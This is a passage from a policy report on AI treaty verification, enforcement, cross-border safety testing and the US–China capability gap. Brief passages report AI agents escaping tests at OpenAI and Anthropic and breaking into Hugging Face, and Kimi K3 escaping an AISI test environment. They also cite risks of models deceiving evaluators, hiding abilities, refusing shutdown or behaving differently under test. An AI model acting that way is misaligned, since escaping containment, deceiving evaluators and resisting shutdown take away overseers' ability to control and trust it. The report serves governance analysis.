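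Deterrence can fail entirely if a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all others. Suppose it values that prize at 1,000 rather than 10. With a penalty of 30, the chance of detection would have to exceed 97 percent to deter it. The penalty might also never be imposed, since nobody could punish a country that had already won. Detection would then help only if it came early enough to stop the project.

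Scher and colleagues, by contrast, expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, including the people of the country that builds it, so they call the incentive to cheat illusory. A government that shared this view would need hardly any inspectors to keep it from cheating. But its rivals could not be sure it held that view, and might still demand nearly perfect detection. How much verification a treaty needs therefore depends heavily on what each government believes about the technology and what it thinks its rivals believe.

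### The time to regain capability

A country can also break a treaty openly, by expelling the inspectors and using the chips in its declared data centres. The other parties are then certain to detect the violation, but they may not be able to respond within the breakout time, which is how long the country needs to build the forbidden system after it starts trying. A hundred thousand H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in three days, while the dispute procedure in the Scher draft takes at least six days to get an inspector into a suspected site if each step takes the full time allowed.

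The draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal. During that year the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government in a hurry would probably ignore both requirements. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions.

Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, by the draft's estimate, but everyone would lose the benefits of the AI they already have. Scher and colleagues consider that loss too great and mention milder options. The two countries could install kill-switches in each other's clusters, require several governments to sign the licences that keep chips running, or keep important data centres in third countries. Any of these would give a rival some control over data centres that ordinary businesses depend on.

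Lengthening the breakout time by destroying chips makes open withdrawal less attractive, but it also makes a secret reserve of chips far more valuable. If both countries keep their chips, the victim of a secret violation can resume training at once, and the cheat's lead is no longer than the time the violation went unnoticed. But if both destroy their chips and one secretly keeps 10,000, the other may need years to catch up. Countries should therefore destroy their chips only after inspectors have become good at finding hidden sites.

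### Two precedents from nuclear arms control

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could pick up underground explosions but could not always distinguish small ones from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Talks on a complete ban broke down because the Americans, who had reduced their demand by 1963, still wanted seven visits a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were easier to detect from a distance, but allowed underground testing to continue.

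The negotiators saved part of the agreement by banning what they could verify. Scher and colleagues cite this precedent for a staged version of their register, in which countries would declare data centres of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 in the following thirty. An AI treaty could start this way, but it would have to expand to stay safe, because better algorithms would make the sites outside it more useful each year. Training also produces no signal like the shock wave of an underground explosion, which instruments in other countries can detect, and by the time inspectors arrive at a data centre, its chips may have returned to ordinary work.

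The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how far two hostile powers have gone in allowing on-site inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up most of their missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons, and for thirteen years each could inspect places where the other had made them. At the gates of some former missile factories, inspectors weighed vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-rayed some of them, but did not enter the factory. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles, developed late in the Cold War, helped make the treaty possible. This is a good reason to develop AI verification before governments are ready to negotiate.

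Inspectors could monitor the perimeter of a data centre in a similar way, measuring its power, heat and network traffic without exposing its secrets. But missiles were easier to check, because they are large and any missile of the banned type violated the INF Treaty. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so inspectors would have to judge what the chips are doing as well as count them, and someone could carry the finished model out of the building on a small storage device.

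The INF Treaty had no expiry date, but its inspection provisions expired long before the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. An AI treaty would need inspections for as long as its limits applied.

### Withholding chips and imposing sanctions

*Toward a Global Regime* distinguishes between enforcement that prevents a breach and enforcement that punishes one. It compares prevention to payroll tax, which employers withhold before paying wages, and punishment to the authorities pursuing unpaid tax afterwards. Prevention has the advantage that no government needs the courage to punish a powerful rival.

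Control over chip supplies can reward countries for joining a treaty and punish them for leaving. Under the Scher draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. Cutting off supplies works slowly, because a country's existing chips remain useful for several years, and it works less well against a country that makes its own. Scher and colleagues would therefore control chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. They worry that a country could join, build up its factories and then withdraw.

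Aguirre also proposes chip licences on his website, Keep the Future Human. These would act faster, since a regulator could stop a model by withholding the next licence. But a government that controlled both the chips and the signing keys could keep issuing licences to itself.

Aguirre would also make companies strictly liable for harm done by advanced AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous. Keep the Future Human proposes that executives be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Such liability could restrain a private firm in a country with independent courts, but it would not restrain a secret government programme.

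Sanctions have a mixed record. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions, but sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The Security Council could not impose sanctions on the United States or China, since each can veto its resolutions. The two countries could still sanction each other, at great cost to both economies, but a training run that takes weeks might be over before the sanctions hurt.

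### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. It argues that sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

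The idea's one real strength is that it could deter a government that thinks winning would be decisive, because it aims to prevent the win instead of punishing the winner afterwards. But a rival must recognise a bid for dominance in time. That is harder than recognising a nuclear attack, because the bid might consist of better algorithms and a company's internal use of its own models, which look like normal business from outside. Unless the two sides agree on what counts as a bid, one could strike too late, or strike a project that was never a bid for dominance.

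Sabotage may also only delay a determined state. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but Iran continued its nuclear programme, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but China or the United States could if the other attacked its data centres. A leader might reasonably doubt that a rival would risk nuclear retaliation to stop a training run. Covert cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but the damage they do is easier to repair.

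A treaty could supply some of what the threat of sabotage lacks. The Scher draft defines the forbidden activity in FLOP, gives both sides evidence about it and sets out when an attack has to stop. But it also gathers chips into fewer, declared sites, partly because these are easier to disable. A government that took the threat seriously would have good reason to disperse, bury or hide its data centres instead, which would make them harder to inspect as well as harder to attack.

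## How far can shared standards and safety tests go without a treaty?

Governments can apply some AI safety rules across borders without a treaty in three ways. They can make compliance a condition of selling in their market. They can agree on technical standards and tests, so that a result from one country is useful in another. And a government whose companies run the best models can decide who may use them.

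### Access to the European market

The EU AI Act covers companies that provide or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based (*Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins). A developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco that wants European customers therefore has to follow it.

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose model, one with many different uses, must document it, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), they must test these models (partly by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect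 the models from cyberattack. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not free a developer from these duties.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for AI models since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

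Fines for model developers can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a developer that gives its models away has less to fear from a fine than one that sells them. The threat of losing the EU market may matter more to Chinese companies than fines. A Shanghai government platform for firms expanding abroad offers a compliance guide, 华东政法大学's *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告* (2026). The guide explains that the Act uses market access to reach far beyond the EU.

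The AI Office first used its powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked some of the most advanced developers about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. It also asked more than 30 companies for summaries of their training data, which they had not published. Arab48 reports that Chinese firms received requests too. It also says that the 30 companies had to answer questions about safety, but Mondaq's account is probably right because it separates the two sets of requests more carefully.

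The safety questions had become urgent that summer, when more than 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic reported similar escapes. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) says that on 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

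Even a company that is required to report cannot provide information it does not have. The Commission is therefore building its own secure test environments, according to etailment, and adding 38 people to the AI Office, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. In November the office was still analysing the answers to its first requests.

### Tests that several governments run together

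Governments can also pool their testing. In November 2024, ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. Most founding members were represented by a government body that studies or tests advanced models. The members have since renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

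In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and a language model both rated the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the language model's ratings sometimes differed from the human reviewers'. Two institutes that want comparable results therefore have to agree on translations and marking instructions as well as questions.

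That exercise measured how models answer harmful requests, not whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself, which matters more for the most severe risks. A later exercise tested agents, including on cybersecurity tasks, but its main purpose was still to improve the testing method.

China's counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its origins. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it more of an engagement platform than a supervision system, because it is not yet set up to do much testing itself. If the association joined the network, it would give China a voice there but add little testing capacity.

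Foreign institutes can test many Chinese models without China's cooperation, because anyone can download the weights. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, says that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. But such a test comes after the release, when a bad result can no longer keep the model from the public.

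### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator would work inside an AI company on behalf of an outside organisation. With enough access, the evaluator could watch a model during training and see how the company uses it internally, long before a release test. The evaluator could also look for incidents the company had missed.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators, as part of a wider proposal on the pace of AI development. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. China has not proposed anything similar, according to The Standard. How far a foreign government could rely on these evaluators would depend on who appoints them, what they may inspect and whether they can publish a finding against the company's wishes. The EU already requires developers of very capable models to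 have outside experts test them, as Virkkunen pointed out in November, but an outsider learns much less from an occasional test than from working inside the company.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, also includes outside scrutiny. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can penalise a company for breaking it. A company that dismissed its auditor would risk its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill.

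### What China requires at home

Mint reports that China has since 2022 issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic voices and faces, generative AI and the labelling of AI content. The generative AI rules of August 2023 apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

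TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, detailed that assessment in a technical document in 2024. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions from a second bank, which contains questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions from a third bank, which contains legitimate questions, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

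The 31 risks mostly concern what the model writes, such as forbidden political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The pass marks would be far too lax for requests for help with weapons. If a model answers 5 percent of the requests it should refuse, and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 14 times has about an even chance of getting an answer.

TC260's newer guidance looks much further ahead. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, divides risks into three classes:

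- Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. They include models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse to shut down.
- Application risks come from use and misuse, for instance through agents, robots and automated cyberattacks.
- Secondary risks are effects on society and the environment, and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

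The framework is not a law. Regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, in a state television interview carried by 杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Officials want companies to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results and regulators to make spot checks, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the regulator, conceded that China urgently needs regular specialist tests to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards.

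Binding rules on loss of control may follow. In a policy issued in May 2026, the regulator and two ministries told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The Standard reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents.

### Where a common test would be possible

The American laboratories define their own risk categories. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. DeepSeek published a comparable policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The Commission's list includes the same risks, plus radiological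 and nuclear incidents and threats to fundamental rights.

China's official framework is much broader. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that it covers all the catastrophic risks that concern Americans, along with threats to the state's ideology and to cultural diversity. The framework also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

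| Risk | EU | China's Framework 3.0 | DeepSeek | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part, through self-improving AI |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threats to state ideology | No | Yes | No | No |
| Export controls that cut off supplies | No | Yes | No | No |

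Cyberattacks look like the best place to start with shared tests, because success is easy to define. Testers can build a simulated network and see whether the model reaches a particular machine, and the result depends little on language or political values. Tests for biological weapons are harder to share, because the questions and correct answers could help an attacker. In tests for loss of control, a model may recognise the test and behave differently, a weakness that Framework 3.0 describes.

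Two rival governments could start by running the same cyber test on an open-weight model, which each can get without the other's help. Suppose each runs a simulated attack 100 times, and the model succeeds 60 times in one government's test and 70 times in the other's. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the 10-point gap. With 1,000 runs each, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and a 10-point gap would indicate that the two test set-ups differ. Once their results agreed, each government would have more reason to trust the other's method. It would still need evidence that its rival had honestly reported the results for closed models, and that the tested weights were the ones in use.

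*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle for AI Model Supremacy* (MacCarthy, 2026) goes further. It proposes that a neutral body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that authorised auditors test models against them before release. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face could host a foreign open-weight model in the United States only if it had passed. China might adopt a similar scheme or rely on the American one. The proposal would treat American and Chinese models alike, which matters because each government suspects the other of using safety as a pretext. But the auditors would have to examine Chinese models before release, and the Chinese government is unlikely to allow that unless Chinese auditors can do the same with American models.

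### Deciding who may use a model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off any customer, so a government with authority over the company can decide who uses the model anywhere in the world. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, and one of them, Fable 5, briefly went offline worldwide, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). The administration later lifted the controls.

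MacCarthy calls the outcome a de facto licensing regime, in which American officials decide whether a model is available to the public, only to approved users, or to nobody. He thinks one motive was the suspicion that Chinese groups could use American models to attack critical infrastructure.

This method is fast and needs no foreign government's consent, but people can evade it. American companies officially refuse Chinese users, yet MacCarthy reports that many Chinese researchers reach the models through proxies abroad. The method also alarms allies. At the G7 summit that June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned Trump and the heads of AI companies that an overnight shut-off would harm the companies as well as their European customers.

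As an alternative to American models, European firms can run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. 虎嗅网 reports that Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into its software. Cost plays a large part in such decisions. The same article says that the company Lindy cut its running costs by about 95 percent when it moved from Anthropic's Claude to a DeepSeek model. Still, if Washington often uses its control over American models, it will push more users towards models that no government can switch off.

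China may be moving towards similar controls. MacCarthy wrote in July that it was starting to require its most capable models to stay closed, with access for approved users only, and that officials had told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models. DeepSeek's December policy fits this direction, although it is a company's policy and does not close any particular model. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out its three levels:

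- If a model is weaker than the best existing open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish the weights.
- If it matches or beats the best open-weight model but is below the global frontier, DeepSeek must first analyse the danger, reduce it, test the model without its safeguards and approve the release.
- If it is at or above the global frontier, DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless it can show a sufficient margin of safety.

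DeepSeek applies the levels separately to each kind of risk, so a model that is less capable than its rivals overall can still fall under the strictest rule for cyberattacks. Testing without safeguards is sensible because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

The scheme's weakness is that it defines its lower levels by what competitors have already released. If another developer publishes a model that is very good at cyberattacks, a slightly less capable DeepSeek model falls into the lowest level, however dangerous both are. There is a fair argument for this, because a dangerous model adds less harm when a more dangerous one is already available. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the limit for all the others. An absolute threshold, such as success in a particular simulated attack, would avoid this problem, and a common international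 test could provide one.

### Models beyond the reach of these rules

Market rules apply most strongly once a company offers a model to customers, and China's filing system likewise applies to public services. But a company may use a model internally for months before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Embedded evaluators could check models during this period, but only in companies that choose to let them in.

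Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which still circulates widely although its publisher withdrew it after people found that it could produce child sexual abuse material. TC260's framework also acknowledges that the developer of an open model cannot repair every copy.

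Authorities can press the platforms that distribute such models. When an EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission immediately questioned Google, Apple and Meta about the availability of such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This pressure can keep a tool away from most casual users, but it does little against a criminal group that already has the file or gets it from a server outside the EU.

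Many open models also reach the public without published safety results. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that SemiAnalysis found such results for only 3.6 percent (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but foreign regulators cannot rely on results they have not seen.

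Finally, a developer can do without a market with strict rules if it has others. *DeepSeek One Year Later* describes how Western regulators restricted DeepSeek after its breakthrough in January 2025, while its use grew rapidly in the rest of the world. A military programme doesn't need customers, and if it trains its own models on its own chips, the EU and the US can withhold only further shipments of hardware.

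## How far behind is China, and what keeps it there?

Chinese AI models can do roughly what the best American models could do half a year earlier. Published estimates of this lag range from about three to twelve months, and they differ on whether it is shrinking. The argument that American restraint would let China catch up depends on how large the lag is, what causes it and whether those causes will last.

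### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points. This gap is a fair proxy for the one between China and the United States, because most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

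The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found a longer lag that spring. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI rated the model on par with GPT-5, which was eight months older, and concluded that the gap was widening. DeepSeek had compared its model with the much newer Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

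*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers two Chinese models and looks only at cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap on the short tasks had narrowed.

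A stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, appeared the same month, and the British and American governments' institutes tested it together (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). In one test, a model must turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 percent, while the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 76.2 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

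The gap looks almost negligible in two other assessments. Stanford's 2026 AI Index calls the performance gap "effectively closed", Mint reports. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that the best Chinese model scored 3 percent below the best American one on LiveBench, a general test of questions and puzzles, compared with 15 percent below earlier in the year (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)).

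The table adds two later results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and an estimate from *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and favours more caution over AI.

| Evaluation | Date | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, many tests | 4 months |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 months |
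| AISI | July 2026 | Two Chinese models and American models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open and closed models, visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | October 2026 | Best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench | 3 percent |
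| Stanford, in Mint | 2026 | Chinese and American model performance | "Effectively closed" |

### Why the figures differ

Models with similar scores can still be many months apart. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best 83.4. When the leading models already get most questions right, a test leaves little room for a better model to score much higher. On the browser test, which is much harder, the American score was more than double the Chinese one. Stanford's phrase also describes performance, and Mint reports it without giving a lag in months.

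A lag in months measures how long ago an American model first reached a Chinese model's current score. It does not predict how long the Chinese developer will need to reach today's best American score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. Similarly, Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

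The size of the measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, probably because developers can prepare for a test they have seen. CAISI's result rests partly on a private test, which may explain why its estimate of the lag is twice Epoch AI's.

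Private tests may also exaggerate the gap. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside providers to keep the questions secret, and those providers' versions may perform worse than the developer's own. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, criticizes CAISI and Epoch AI for testing coding with a simple standard set-up when developers train their models to work inside more elaborate tools. It adds that CAISI's result depends heavily on its particular mix of tests. The Decoder suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda.

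AISI found that the gap was narrowing and CAISI found that it was widening, while Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four. Some of this disagreement is probably noise. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 on the ECI runs from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158. The lag is also smallest just after a Chinese release, and Bloomberg Intelligence measured it the month after DeepSeek released a new model.

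For safety, the private and harder tests deserve more weight because they come closer to measuring the abilities that worry governments. On those tests, China appears to be six to eight months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote at the end of November that the gap could grow to nine months. All of these figures fall within the three-to-twelve-month range in *Red Lines*, the CNAS report on Chinese AI.

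### What the tests leave out

Outside evaluators mostly test released models, so the American lead inside the laboratories could be longer than the tests show. For example, Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no ECI score. If DeepSeek follows its December policy of keeping its most advanced weights private, comparisons of open and closed models will also start to understate what Chinese developers have.

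Test scores also don't measure how many people can use a model at once. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. It reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Computing power matters more as demand grows, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens is rising much faster than the capacity to produce them. If AI systems take over more of AI research, the country with more chips can also run more of those systems.

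Low prices offset part of this disadvantage. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although prices are not a reliable measure of how much computation a model needs. Many users also do not need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

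### More capability than the chips would predict

With so little computing power, China ought to be much further behind. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Suppose a developer has one sixteenth of its rival's compute, learns of every new algorithm at once and gets no other help. It then has to wait until the requirement has fallen sixteenfold:

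wait = log 16 / log 3 ≈ 2.5 years

The measured lag is about a fifth of that. National totals exaggerate the difference, because no company uses all of a country's chips in one training run, but single runs show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two ECI points of it. It also scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, whose training compute is estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI labels both American figures speculative, but the pattern would disappear only if they were far too high.

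Chinese developers are therefore either unusually efficient or getting help from outside, and probably both.

### Where China gets its chips

Epoch AI estimates that China has 1.12 million H100-equivalents, or 5.5 percent of the world total. Adding its separate estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips brings the total for China to about 1.8 million, or 9 percent. If both estimates are right, smuggling has enlarged China's stock by more than half. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggling would have more than doubled the stock.

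Licensed chip sales currently add little to China's computing power. The Trump administration has let Nvidia sell its H200 to China with case-by-case approval. The H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has faster memory. But Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped these sales. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October. According to The Standard, Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero.

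Huawei, the main domestic supplier, shipped an estimated 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024. SMIC has to print their circuits without EUV machines, which takes more steps and creates more chances for defects.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory may limit Huawei's production of AI chips sooner than SMIC's ability to make the processors does. A large AI chip needs roughly five to eight stacks of this memory, so the seven million stacks that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 would be enough for 0.9 to 1.4 million chips. Once Chinese companies have used them up, Huawei will depend on smuggled stacks and Chinese memory makers.

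Ahmed links delays at Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, to its access to chips, and reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. A developer that changes chip suppliers has to rewrite much of its software, so the move may slow DeepSeek at first even if Huawei can supply enough chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also rented chips they could not buy. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* of January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. Three gigawatts could power about three million H100s, more than Epoch AI's figure for China including smuggled chips. The real number must be lower, because the sites also serve other customers and do other work.

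In May 2025 BIS, the American export-control agency, warned that training models for Chinese companies could lead to penalties if the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). BIS did not issue a general restriction until 16 November 2026, in a rule that took effect three days later.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule treats Macau and about 20 other places the same way. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones and covers access through intermediaries.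 The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese customers.

The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would take about seven and a half months to supply the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, and almost 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese company that stayed below the limit could still train a respectable model, but the model would be out of date by the time training finished.

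The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report every month. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier has to assume the worst. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

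How tight this will be depends largely on BIS. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says that officials will decide each application on its merits, so they could approve many. The Vanguard USA adds that commercial recommender systems, such as those behind social media feeds, are exempt, which could matter a great deal to ByteDance. A front company that hides its Chinese owner may also get past a supplier's checks. The main threat to a data centre that breaks the rule is the loss of future chips, which is a weaker deterrent if the owner doesn't plan to expand.

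### Copying, talent and energy

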